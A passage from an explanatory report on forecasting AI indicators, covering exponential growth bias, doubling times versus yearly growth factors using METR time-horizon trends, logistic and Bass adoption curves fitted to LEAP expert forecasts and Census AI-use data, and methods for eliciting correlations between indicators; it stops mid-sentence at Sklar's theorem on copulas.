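Suppose an indicator doubles every four months, so that it grows by a factor of 2³ = 8 in a year. Someone with θ = 0.5 perceives a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, as if the indicator doubled every eight months. Over two years the true factor is 64 and she perceives 8, and over four years it is 4,096 and she perceives 64. Forecasts that look only a little low for next year could therefore be far too low for 2040.

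Levy and Tasoff instead model perceived growth as a weighted average of exponential and straight-line growth. With equal weights and four-month periods, the same indicator seems to grow sixfold in a year, the average of 8 and 4. Over four years it seems to grow about 2,050-fold, compared with 64-fold in Stango and Zinman's model. An analyst would therefore correct a long-range forecast very differently depending on which model they used.

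A linear forecast also depends on the period over which the growth rate is stated. Someone who hears "100% every four months" and adds the same amount each period will forecast 4 times the starting level after a year. If she hears the same growth stated as "700% a year", she will forecast 8 times, which is correct.

### Growth rates and doubling times

During the first wave of COVID-19, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested the effect of stating growth as a daily rate or as a doubling time. The participants were 459 students in Switzerland, none of them in mathematics or the natural sciences. They read about a country with 974 cases. Some were told that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth. A second pair of questions used slower growth, of 9% a day or a doubling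 every eight days. The students knew the growth rule, so Jones's objection doesn't apply.

Half of the sample estimated the number of cases after 30 days without using a calculator. The last column of the table gives the θ at which Stango and Zinman's formula produces the median answer.

| Wording | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 999,000 | 15,000 | 90% | 0.61 |
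| Doubles every 3 days | 997,000 | 256,000 | 67% | 0.20 |
| 9% a day | 12,900 | 5,000 | 65% | 0.37 |
| Doubles every 8 days | 13,100 | 15,000 | 41% | −0.05 |

The bias varies with both the wording and the speed of growth, so an analyst cannot measure θ once and correct for it. At 26% a day, adding 26% of the original 974 cases each day gives about 8,600, and the median answer was not far above that. Doubling times probably help because people can count doublings. Thirty days contain ten doublings, and 256,000 is 1,000 doubled eight times, so the median student may have doubled correctly but stopped two doublings short.

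The other half of the sample estimated how long the country would take to reach one million cases. With fast growth, the correct answer is 30 days, and the median student gave 30 days under both wordings. With slow growth, the correct answer is 80 days, and the median was 90 days among students given the growth rate and 80 among those given the doubling time. Level questions have advantages over date questions for AI indicators, but in this study the students asked for a date did better than those asked for a level.

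Errors also look smaller when measured in days. At 26% daily growth, a ten-day error in the date is equivalent to a tenfold error in cases. The answer "30 days" may also be partly a lucky guess, since a month is a natural answer, though 80 days is not. A surveyor asking about an exponentially growing indicator could ask for both a level and a date and show the expert any conflict between them.

The students did worst when they had to judge a change in speed. They estimated how many cases the country would avoid within 30 days by cutting growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer is about 986,000, but the median was 8,600, or 82,000 for students who were given the growth rates as doubling times. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) compares these answers with the same students' forecasts for fast and slow growth. Most students whose estimate of avoided cases didn't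 match the difference between their two forecasts gave an estimate that was smaller. A surveyor who wants to know how much a slowdown in AI would matter should therefore ask for the level with and without the slowdown, then subtract.

### Expertise, teaching and charts

Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. Among the students who estimated case numbers, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times thought most other participants had given answers that were too low. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found that the amount people would pay for help with the arithmetic was only weakly related to how much it helped them.

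Mathematical training seems to help less than one might expect. In *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, participants from the humanities and the formal sciences were equally biased before a short lesson, although those with more mathematics learned more from it. Timmers and Wagenaar write that experience in the 1975 experiments mainly made people give larger numbers, without making them more sensitive to the growth rate. None of these participants were specialists forecasting an indicator in their own field, so the findings may not apply to AI researchers.

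According to Schonger and Sele, teaching sometimes reduces the bias and sometimes has almost no effect. Breaking the calculation into steps is a promising method. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. In a later experiment, participants who worked through intermediate steps were less biased. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes a similar experiment with political science students.

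Wagenaar and Timmers, however, report that extrapolating year by year did no better than extrapolating in one jump. The results may differ because Lammers and colleagues told people the doubling time, while Wagenaar's participants had to work out the rate themselves. Working in steps helps with the multiplication but can't correct a misjudged rate, so LEAP's intermediate dates might help an expert who has already settled on a growth rate, but not one who is guessing it from a chart.

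A logarithmic axis makes exponential growth look like a straight line, which people extend well. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that 521 people extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each extended 20 charts of COVID-19 cases. Their underestimates were largest on linear axes late in an outbreak, and their extrapolations were close to correct on logarithmic axes. But either scale can mislead in the wrong context, according to *The exponential growth bias in graphs*. For example, a logarithmic chart of the share of work hours that are AI-assisted could lead experts to draw a straight line past 100%.

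Surveyors can also often replace a rising AI indicator with a falling one. Instead of asking how many problems a dollar's worth of computing will solve, they can ask how much it will cost to solve one problem. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students in Utrecht falling series, such as one that started near 25,000 and lost about 60% of its value each year. The median student took account of 54% to 65% of the exponent, compared with about 20% for rising series, and the best quarter gave correct answers.

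### A range in days is not a range in levels

METR's doubling times for the length of tasks AI systems can complete show how much the unit used to express a rate matters. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR fitted trends from three starting points.

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

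The annual growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 365 divided by the doubling time in days. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20%, and in May it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. That month, the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time for METR's 80% measure at 4.2 months, or about sevenfold growth per year.

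Suppose an expert's median doubling time is 131 days and she gives a range of 42 days either side, from 89 to 173. Her range is symmetrical in days, but it implies growth of 4.3 to 17 times over one year, with a median of 6.9, and 19 to 295 times over two years, with a median of 48. If she had thought in yearly factors and given a symmetrical range with the same lower end, its upper end would have been 9.5 times a year instead of 17.

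An analyst can convert quantiles of doubling time directly into quantiles of yearly growth, as long as she reverses their order, because a shorter doubling time means faster growth. But converting an average doubling time doesn't give the average yearly growth. If one expert gives a doubling time of 89 days and another gives 196, the average doubling time implies growth of 5.9 times a year, while the average of their yearly growth factors is 10.4. An analyst who reports a mean rate must therefore say whether she averaged doubling times or yearly factors.

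The rule of 72, which Schonger and Sele recommend for everyday use, estimates doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. For growth of 9% a day it correctly gives 8 days, but it fails when the percentage is very large. A quantity that doubles every 89 days grows by about 1,600% a year, and from that rate the rule gives a doubling time of 16 days.

### Three ways to ask for a rate

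A surveyor can ask for a growth factor, a doubling time or a speed relative to the past. Growth factors can express decline, since a factor of 0.9 means a fall of 10%, but people who start from them tend to underestimate later levels. Doubling times led to better estimates of levels in the Swiss experiment, but an expert who thinks growth may stop has no number to give, because an indicator that never doubles has no doubling time. The same difficulty led some ESPAI respondents to answer "never".

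The 2016 ESPAI asked researchers whether progress in machine learning had been faster in the first or second half of their careers. Of those who replied, 67% chose the second half and 10% the first. The question is easy to answer, but a respondent can choose the second half even if the growth rate never changed. If an indicator doubles every year for six years, it rises from 1 to 8 in the first three years and from 8 to 64 in the next three. The second gain is eight times the first, although the percentage growth is the same.

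Forecasts of a speed-up are just as ambiguous. If progress on an indicator that doubles every four months becomes "twice as fast", the indicator might double every two months and grow 64-fold in a year, or its yearly gain might double from 7 to 14 times the starting value, leaving it 15 times as large. Respondents also need to know which past period to use as the baseline. Halving the doubling time of METR's trend since 2019 gives growth of about 13 times a year, while halving that of its trend since 2024 gives nearly 300 times. Questions about relative speed are therefore useful for recording respondents' impressions of the direction of change, but a surveyor who needs levels should state the past rate and show what level each answer implies.

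### What happened to energy forecasts

Meng, Way and co-authors (2021) compared expert forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. They also tested simple models that assume costs fall by a constant percentage each year, or each time cumulative production doubles. The models did better than the experts overall, but both underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies.

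Exponential growth bias can't explain all of the error, because the formula doesn't rely on intuition and still missed in the same direction as the experts. Costs also fall over time, and people should find a falling series easier to extrapolate. Meng and co-authors suggest that policies and market forces changed the energy sector, which neither an expert nor a trend line would necessarily have predicted.

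Two surveys of wind power experts show how forecasters respond after underestimating a rate of change. In 2015, experts expected costs to fall by 24% to 30% between 2014 and 2030, depending on the type of wind power. Costs then fell much faster than predicted. In a second survey, published in 2021, experts expected a fall of 17% to 35% between 2019 and 2035. Both forecasts cover sixteen years and imply a decline of about 2% a year, so the experts lowered their starting point but barely changed their expected rate. They may be right if the rapid fall was a one-off. An AI panel that updates its baseline every year but keeps the same growth rate could likewise forecast too low every time.

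### An untested claim about AI

Some writers assume that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that AI may be another case of humanity failing to understand the exponential function. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) make a similar claim, citing the physicist Albert Bartlett, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Neither paper tests whether people who forecast AI indicators have the bias. Experts have underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks, but low forecasts can have many causes.

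LEAP's median forecast is that METR's 80% measure will rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 by the end of the year. An unbiased forecaster would give that answer if she expected a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's trend since 2019. Someone who expected a doubling every four months should have answered about 6.4 hours, so for her 3.4 would be a sign of strong bias, with θ at about 0.44. The forecast alone can't show whether the experts expected slower growth or were biased. FRI could find out by asking the same experts for a doubling time and a level, in random order, and checking whether the answers agree.

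### When the exponential is the larger error

Correcting for the bias improves a forecast only if growth continues at the same rate. In the Swiss scenario, cases that double every three days would reach eight million, about the country's population, after 39 days, so that rate could not last six weeks.

The same thing can happen to AI indicators that have a ceiling. If the share of AI-assisted work hours kept growing from 4.1% in late 2024 at the 28% a year that LEAP's median forecast implies, it would reach 166% by late 2039. Someone with θ = 0.5 would forecast 26%, which is possible. Growth in an indicator without a ceiling, such as investment or electricity use, can also slow when money or power stations run short. O'Neill and colleagues extrapolate a seven-month doubling to systems 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030, but add that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

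An expert who forecasts values below an exponential trend may have exponential growth bias, or may expect growth to slow. A surveyor can find out by asking her when she expects the growth rate to halve and at what level she expects the indicator to plateau.

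## Adoption curves drawn from expert judgment

An expert who expects AI-assisted work hours to grow quickly and later level off has an S-shaped curve in mind. The simplest is the **logistic curve**. If N(t) is the indicator's level at time t, then

N(t) = m / (1 + e^(−k(t − h))).

The ceiling, m, is the level that the indicator approaches and never passes. The midpoint, h, is the date when the indicator reaches half of the ceiling. A later h moves the whole S-curve to the right, so the curve starts later. The speed, k, determines how steep the S-curve is. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.39/k years, so a speed of 0.4 means about eleven years.

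Each year the ratio of the indicator's level to its remaining distance from the ceiling grows by the same percentage, about 49% at a speed of 0.4. The indicator itself grows at nearly that rate while it is far below the ceiling, so the early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. Growth slows as the indicator gets closer to the ceiling.

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a related model in 1969 that also explains where the first adopters come from:

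dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N).

Here N is the number of adopters so far and m − N is the number of future adopters. Each year, a share p of future adopters adopt regardless of what others do, perhaps because they saw an advertisement. The term qN/m adds the influence of existing adopters, which grows as they become more common. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, future adopters adopt at a rate of 3% a year at launch and 23% a year once half the market has adopted. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with speed q.

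Neither curve can fall, so both suit a question like "Has this firm ever used AI?" better than they suit most published measures. *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine *Exame*, reports that the share of US work hours involving generative AI fell from 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026 to 5.3% in the third. Either curve would have to treat that drop as noise.

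### Parameters or levels

A surveyor can ask an expert to describe an adoption curve by giving its ceiling, the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and the number of years it takes to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Suppose the expert answers 40% of work hours, the middle of 2031 and eleven years. The curve then passes through 4% at the end of 2025, 8% at the end of 2027 and 18% at the end of 2030. The surveyor could instead have asked for those three levels and calculated the curve from them.

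Statisticians who design elicitations usually advise asking about quantities the expert could in principle observe. No one can observe a ceiling on a particular day, and "half adoption" has no meaning until the expert has decided what full adoption is. Her answers for the ceiling, midpoint and speed also depend on one another. If she considers a ceiling of 100% instead of 40%, she has to move the midpoint to about 2035 to keep her forecasts for the next few years the same. An analyst who combined the higher ceiling with her original midpoint and speed would get a curve showing 10% at the end of 2025, more than twice her own figure. A surveyor who asks for parameters should therefore ask for a separate midpoint and speed for each ceiling, and show the expert the levels her answers imply.

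Levels are easier to judge and score, but near-term levels contain very little information about the ceiling. A logistic curve with a 40% ceiling fits LEAP's median forecasts of AI-assisted work hours (the 4%, 8% and 18% in the example above) almost exactly, and one with a 100% ceiling and a slightly lower speed fits them nearly as well.

| | 40% ceiling | 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Speed from 2025 to 2027 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
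| Speed from 2027 to 2030 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year of half adoption | 2031 | 2035 |
| Share at the end of 2032 | 26% | 29% |
| Share at the end of 2035 | 34% | 51% |
| Share at the end of 2040 | 39% | 83% |

The last four rows assume that each curve keeps its 2027–2030 speed. The two forecasts differ by three percentage points in 2032 and 44 points in 2040.

Exactly one logistic curve passes through the three medians, and its ceiling is 37%. If the median for 2027 had been 7.5% instead of 8%, the ceiling would have been about 100%. At 8.5% it would have been 27%, and at 7.3% the three points would lie on an exponential curve with no ceiling. A median of 8%, reported to the nearest whole per cent, is therefore compatible with ceilings from 27% to about 100% of work hours. This is because the logistic formula reduces to m × e^(k(t − h)) far below the ceiling, so a low ceiling m with an early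 midpoint h gives nearly the same levels as a high ceiling with a late midpoint.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that when analysts fit the Bass model to real adoption data, the estimated ceiling often lies close to the last observed number of adopters, wherever the data stop. An expert estimating by eye may also set the ceiling too close to the latest value if the last few points on a chart flatten.

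Asking about a more distant date helps a great deal in drawing the whole curve. LEAP asked what share of adults would report using AI every day for companionship or emotional support. Murphy and colleagues report that the figure was 6% at the time of the survey, and that the median expert expected 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040. The logistic curve through these points has a ceiling of about a third of adults. A curve through the first and last points with a 100% ceiling and a steady speed would be at 11% in 2030, four points below the median, and rounding can't explain a gap that large. A panel that wants whole curves could add a date far enough away for the bend to show.

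### The panel's medians are not one expert's curve

Even a well-fitted curve through a panel's medians may describe nobody's opinion. Suppose three experts give these answers for 2025, 2027 and 2030:

- 4%, 5% and 7%
- 3%, 8% and 27%
- 6%, 14% and 18%

The medians are again 4%, 8% and 18%, but each comes from a different person. The first expert expects steady growth of about 12% a year, the second expects a curve that levels off near 70%, and the third expects a boom that is almost over by 2030. None of them expects the 37% ceiling that the medians imply.

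The experts in LEAP disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave a median of 9% or less for 2030, and another quarter gave 30% or more. Fitting a separate curve to each expert's answers would preserve these differences, but each curve's ceiling would still be very sensitive to rounding. FRI could reduce that problem by asking each expert at what level they expect the share to stop rising.

### Borrowing a curve from an earlier technology

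When adoption data do not yet show growth slowing, forecasters often estimate the ceiling or speed of adoption from a technology that has already spread. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its adoption timeline on the history of comparable technologies and warns that its projections rest on limited early data.

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses repeated national surveys of US adults aged 18 to 64, reports that generative AI reached about 44% adoption at work in a third of the time that personal computers took. A forecaster who assumed that AI would spread at the speed computers did would have predicted growth three times too slow, at least for the share of workers who use AI at all. The comparison doesn't show how quickly workers came to spend a large part of the day on computers. Someone forecasting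 hours of AI use needs that history, which may look quite different.

Successful technologies come to mind most easily, so a forecaster should choose the comparison group before looking at its adoption curves, and report the slowest and fastest members along with the average.

### Which adoption?

A change in the wording of a survey question can look like a rise in adoption. Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about use in "producing goods or services", and then it widened the question to "any of its business functions". Allen (2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*) reports that under the old wording the share of firms using AI rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a share just under 10%. Under the new wording the share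 was about 18% at the end of the year.

An analyst who joined the two series would conclude that adoption had nearly doubled in a few months. Multiplying the old figures by a constant wouldn't fix this, because the jump was 159% in manufacturing, where few firms had reported use before, and 47% in professional services. A forecast made in the summer of 2025 that 20% of firms would use AI by the end of 2027 would have come true in May 2026 under the broader question, mostly because the Bureau had changed what it counted.

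The new series has kept rising. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's table of the Bureau's figures, gives 21.8% for late July and 24.6% for early October.

*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that the wording changed again when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", followed by a note giving the former name. The Bureau also changed the examples. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, so this revision seems to have made little difference, though two readings may be too few to show an effect of about a point.

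Willison also recalls a chart from September 2025 that appeared to show AI use, then about 12%, falling among firms with at least 250 employees. A forecaster might reasonably have predicted that adoption would level off near there. On the broader question, use among the same group rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. The levels from the two questions aren't comparable, but a rise of ten points in eight months makes it unlikely that adoption had already leveled off.

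The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, which gives a rare check on adoption forecasts. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms expected to use it by the summer, and Allen finds that actual use matched this by the end of June. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 22% of firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected to use AI within six months. Actual use from May to July was between 20.6% and 21.8%. In the six months to early May 2026, the share of firms expecting to use AI never went above 23%, but actual use was 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November.

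These forecasts are good, and better than assuming no change, but they come from firms answering a yes-or-no question about their own plans over a short period. Neither outside experts nor the firms themselves have that kind of inside knowledge about 2030.

### Any use, hours of use and dependence

Measures of "AI adoption" in the United States range from about 5% to about 80%, depending on whether they count firms, workers or hours.

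| What the survey measures | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce employed by firms that use AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% | December 2025 |
| Workers who used generative AI for work every day in the past week | 12% | November 2025 |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 |

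Allen, who brought most of these surveys together, thinks the gap between 18% and 78% comes mainly from the units and samples. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56.2% of workers, and they use AI most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's 18% only to 32%. That leaves a gap of 46 points, so weighting can't be the main explanation. The 78% comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives. Allen suggests that these executives may know more about AI use in their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, or may feel pressure to report it, and that Census respondents may take the question to mean substantial use.

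Each measure would give a different curve. Adoption is close to its ceiling by the executives' figure but has barely begun when measured by hours. The share of workers who use AI at all may have stalled, since it was 40.7% in November 2025 and 40.5% in August 2026, but the past year's Census figures are a reason not to infer a ceiling from one flat stretch.

Dividing the 5.3% of hours by the 40.5% of workers suggests that the average user spends about 13% of working time with AI, or five hours in a 40-hour week. Records of computer activity suggest that many users spend much less. Exame reports that ActivTrak, which sells monitoring software, analysed 443 million work hours at 1,111 organisations and found that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their hours in AI tools. The samples differ, as Exame notes, and the two methods may also define an assisted hour differently. A worker who spends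 a minute getting an outline from a chatbot and an hour writing the report might count the whole hour as assisted.

The ceiling on AI's share of work hours is easier to think about as the share of workers who use AI multiplied by the share of their hours in which they use it. A ceiling of 40% could mean that 80% of workers use AI for half of their time. A ceiling of 100% would require every worker, including roofers and childminders, to use it for every hour, so it is more an outer limit than a forecast. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current adoption "widespread but shallow". According to the St. Louis Fed's column of the same title (2026), more than 80% of occupations have at least 20% of workers using AI, but only 40% of occupations and less than 3% of tasks have at least half of workers using it. For hours to grow severalfold, most of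 the growth has to come from people in occupations that AI has already reached.

Dependence, a third quantity, describes what would happen if AI were taken away. A bank might use AI for 1% of its staff's hours and still be unable to screen payments for fraud without it, while a firm whose employees use AI all day to polish emails could stop tomorrow with little disruption. Dependence is the most important measure for gradual loss of human influence, and the hardest to find.

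Surveys of small firms come closest. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) summarises a U.S. Chamber of Commerce report in which 66% of small businesses use AI and 78% of those users say that limiting their access would slow their growth, so about half of all small businesses expect that limits would slow them. But the owners are predicting the effect of a loss they haven't experienced, and the Chamber has an interest in the result, since it warns in the same report about the cost of state AI laws.

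A different question produces a much lower figure. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs business programme, in which 86% used AI and 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners aren't typical, since the Census Bureau found in the spring that fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that dependence was still low early in the year. Nine in ten of the nearly 6,000 executives surveyed in four countries said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years, so those firms probably wouldn't notice losing it.

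### How the forecasts compare with measured use

LEAP's published adoption forecasts mostly concern use and hours. They cover work hours, companionship and ride-hailing, where the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US trips by 2030. Businesses and executives have also made forecasts for shorter periods in 2026, including the Census expectations above. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

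Work hours allow the best comparison because the same research team has measured them repeatedly. Assuming steady growth between the LEAP medians for 2025 and 2027, the share would be about 5% in August 2026, close to the measured 5.3%. A quarter earlier, the share on that path would be 4.6%, but The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives a measured share of 6.3%. A comparison in that quarter would have made the experts look much too cautious.

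The choice of quarter has an even larger effect on projections for 2030. The share was 4.1% in November 2024. It grew about 16% a year from then to August 2026, when it was 5.3%, and continued growth at that rate would bring it to 10% at the end of 2030. If the second quarter's 6.3% is used instead, growth is about 33% a year and the projection is 24%. The first projection equals the median forecast of the members of the public who answered LEAP's question, and the second is well above the experts' 18%. The choice of quarter therefore determines which group's forecast is closer to the projection. The share is also approximate, even before sampling error, because workers report their AI use in bands of days and time.

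Forecasts from traders on the small play-money market behind *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030* are more spread out than the experts' median suggests. The market prices imply a median of about 24% for 2030, with a fifth of the probability on "Other", outside the listed ranges that end at 50%. The prices are weak evidence of what will happen because few people have money or points at stake. However, they show that some forecasters reject a 40% ceiling because they think AI could pass it within a few years.

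To reach the experts' 18% on time, the share of assisted hours would have to grow about 33% a year from the August reading, roughly twice its average rate since late 2024. On an S-curve with its midpoint in the 2030s, growth in percentage points can speed up, but the percentage growth rate can't double. If the next few readings stay near 5%, an expert who still expects 18% will need to name something that would restart growth, such as AI agents that work unattended for hours, and then decide whether workers would report those hours as their own.

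## Judging how indicators move together

An expert can carefully forecast each of ten indicators without showing how likely several of them are to move at once. Structural risks such as gradual disempowerment depend on that likelihood. People who lose their jobs to AI can still vote for higher taxes on AI profits, and people whose government stops listening can still withhold their labour. Losing both kinds of leverage in the same few years would leave people in much more trouble. Yet *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of ways to turn expert knowledge into probability distributions, describes asking about each quantity separately as a popular strategy, and LEAP's quantile questions do the same.

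### What separate medians leave open

An expert could forecast five of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as labour's share of output and the complexity of legislation. Reversing the ones that fall as people lose influence makes a higher value always mean a greater loss. If the expert gives a median for each indicator in 2036, the expert is giving each a 1/2 chance of ending above its median.

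A forecaster could give the same medians for five indicators while holding different beliefs about how they move together. If she thinks the five are unrelated, the chance that all of them end above their medians is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If she thinks one cause drives all five up or down together, the chance is 1/2. If she is sure that one indicator will be below its median whenever another is above, the chance is zero.

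*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) calls two quantities dependent if learning about one would change the expert's forecast of the other. Dependence is therefore a property of her beliefs, and a chart of past data can mislead. AI revenue and AI's electricity use have both risen for years, but if she expected both rises, a chart of them doesn't show whether a surprise in one would come with a surprise in the other.

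The usual measure of dependence is a correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for unrelated quantities. Suppose that her beliefs follow a joint bell curve once each indicator is on a suitable scale, an assumption called normal dependence. For two indicators,

P(both above their medians) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π.

This follows from a result that Werner and colleagues give for Blomqvist's β, the probability that two quantities fall on the same side of their medians minus the probability that they fall on opposite sides. Under normal dependence with correlation ρ, β = (2/π) arcsin(ρ). The two probabilities add up to 1, so the probability that both fall on the same side is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. By symmetry, the probability that both are above their medians is half of that. It is 1/3 for a correlation of 0.5, compared with 1/4 for unrelated indicators.

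If every pair of five indicators has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all five end above their medians is 1/6, more than five times the 1/32 for unrelated indicators. Each indicator's surprise can be written as S + Eᵢ, where S is shared by all five, Eᵢ is specific to indicator i, and all six parts are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero. Indicator i ends above its median if Eᵢ is greater than −S. All five do so only if −S is the smallest of six independent draws from the same curve, which has a chance of 1/6. Other correlations need a computer, and the results are below.

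| Correlation between every pair | Chance that all five end above their medians |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 27% |
| 1 | 50% |

The effect is far larger for extreme outcomes. The chance that five unrelated indicators all end above their 90% quantiles is 1 in 100,000. With correlations of 0.5 it is about 1 in 170.

### Four questions about dependence

Suppose a surveyor has an expert's quantiles for two indicators at the end of 2030, the share of work hours that AI assists and AI's share of electricity use. She wants to know how the expert thinks the two will move together by then. The table gives four questions she could ask, with the answers of an expert who sees no connection between the indicators and of one whose beliefs about them have a correlation of 0.5.

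| Method | Sample question | No connection | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct correlation | On a scale from −1 to 1, what is the correlation between the two indicators? | 0 | 0.5 |
| Joint probability | What is the probability that both will be above your medians? | 25% | 33% |
| Conditional quantile | Suppose AI-assisted hours turn out to be at your 90% quantile. At which of your quantiles would you expect AI's share of electricity to be? | 50% | about 69% |
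| Concordance | Pick two countries at random. If country A has the larger share of AI-assisted hours, what is the probability that it also has the larger share of electricity going to AI? | 50% | 67% |

People may find conditional quantiles hard to estimate because the correct answer is closer to the median than they expect. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) gives the example of a man whose height is at the 70th percentile. An expert who expects his weight to be at the 60th percentile places it half as far from the median as his height, which implies a rank correlation of 0.5. An expert who answers "the 70th" is claiming that height completely determines weight.

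The concordance question works well for men because there are millions of them to pick from. Clemen and Reilly warn that it may be less useful for one-time events such as global warming, and the American economy in 2030 is also a one-time event. Comparing countries instead would answer a different question. Rich countries may lead on both AI indicators because they are rich, but that doesn't show whether an unexpected level of AI-assisted hours in America would come with an unexpected level of electricity use there.

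A surveyor can also ask for a conditional probability, such as the chance that electricity will be above its median if hours are above theirs. Or she can ask the expert to choose from seven descriptions, ranging from a very strong negative relationship to a very strong positive one, and convert the choice into a number.

### Which questions people answer well

Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared these six methods in two experiments and found that asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate and seldom produced mathematically inconsistent answers. Werner and colleagues add that the participants were MBA students with some basic training in statistics, who judged pairs such as people's height and weight or the returns on a share and a stock index. Asking for a joint probability was the least accurate method and often implied impossible correlations.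 Asking for a conditional probability ranked fourth for accuracy and was among the worst for consistency. The seven-point verbal scale did well on both measures, although the conversion from words to numbers is informal.

The size of the errors matters as much as the ranking. In an earlier pilot study, Clemen and Reilly used the direct, concordance and conditional quantile methods to ask 58 business students about three pairs of monthly financial returns. The average error was about 0.25 for each method. The students' direct answers understated the strong relationships, averaging 0.81 for two stock indices with a correlation of 0.95, and 0.62 for a carmaker's shares and an index of car companies with a correlation of 0.74.

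Whether an error of 0.25 in a correlation is tolerable depends on the question. Clemen and Reilly tested errors of this size in a made-up decision about buying an aircraft, which depended on four correlated quantities. In half of the cases, the expected profit stayed within 7% of the original. The probability of a joint event is more sensitive. In the example of five indicators, lowering the correlations from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the probability from 17% to 9%, and raising them to 0.75 increases it to 27%. Even 9% is about three times the 3% that comes from ignoring dependence, so a rough correlation is much better than none.

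Direct questions may not work as well for AI. Students have seen many tall and short people, and shares have a price history, but nobody has seen several economies adopt advanced AI. Werner and colleagues describe the evidence for direct questions as a signal rather than a strong conclusion, partly because researchers have mostly tested them on simple examples. Researchers also disagree about what a 1982 study by Gokhale and Press showed. According to Werner and colleagues, it concluded that even trained statisticians have trouble judging correlations from scatterplots, but Clemen and Reilly cite it as showing that people with statistical training can do this reasonably accurately.

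Among 53 published case studies that Werner and colleagues collected, conditional probabilities remained popular despite their poor results in the experiment, largely because many risk models require them as inputs. A surveyor whose model doesn't require them has better options. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found in *Multiple Methods* that averaging correlation judgments across experts, or across several methods used by one expert, can improve accuracy, though each added expert or method helps less than the last. A quick way to combine methods is to ask an expert for a correlation, calculate the concordance or joint probability it implies, and let her revise whichever number she finds less believable.

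People who forecast single indicators well may not be good at judging how indicators move together. Werner and colleagues describe a study in which experts judged the amount and duration of rainfall, and those best calibrated on single quantities were not the best at judging dependence. FRI would therefore need to test forecasters on dependence, for example with pairs of past economic series, to find out whose correlation estimates to trust.

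### Turning the answers into one distribution

A **copula** is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. Write Fᵢ(xᵢ) for the probability that indicator i is at or below xᵢ. In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that any joint distribution F can be written as

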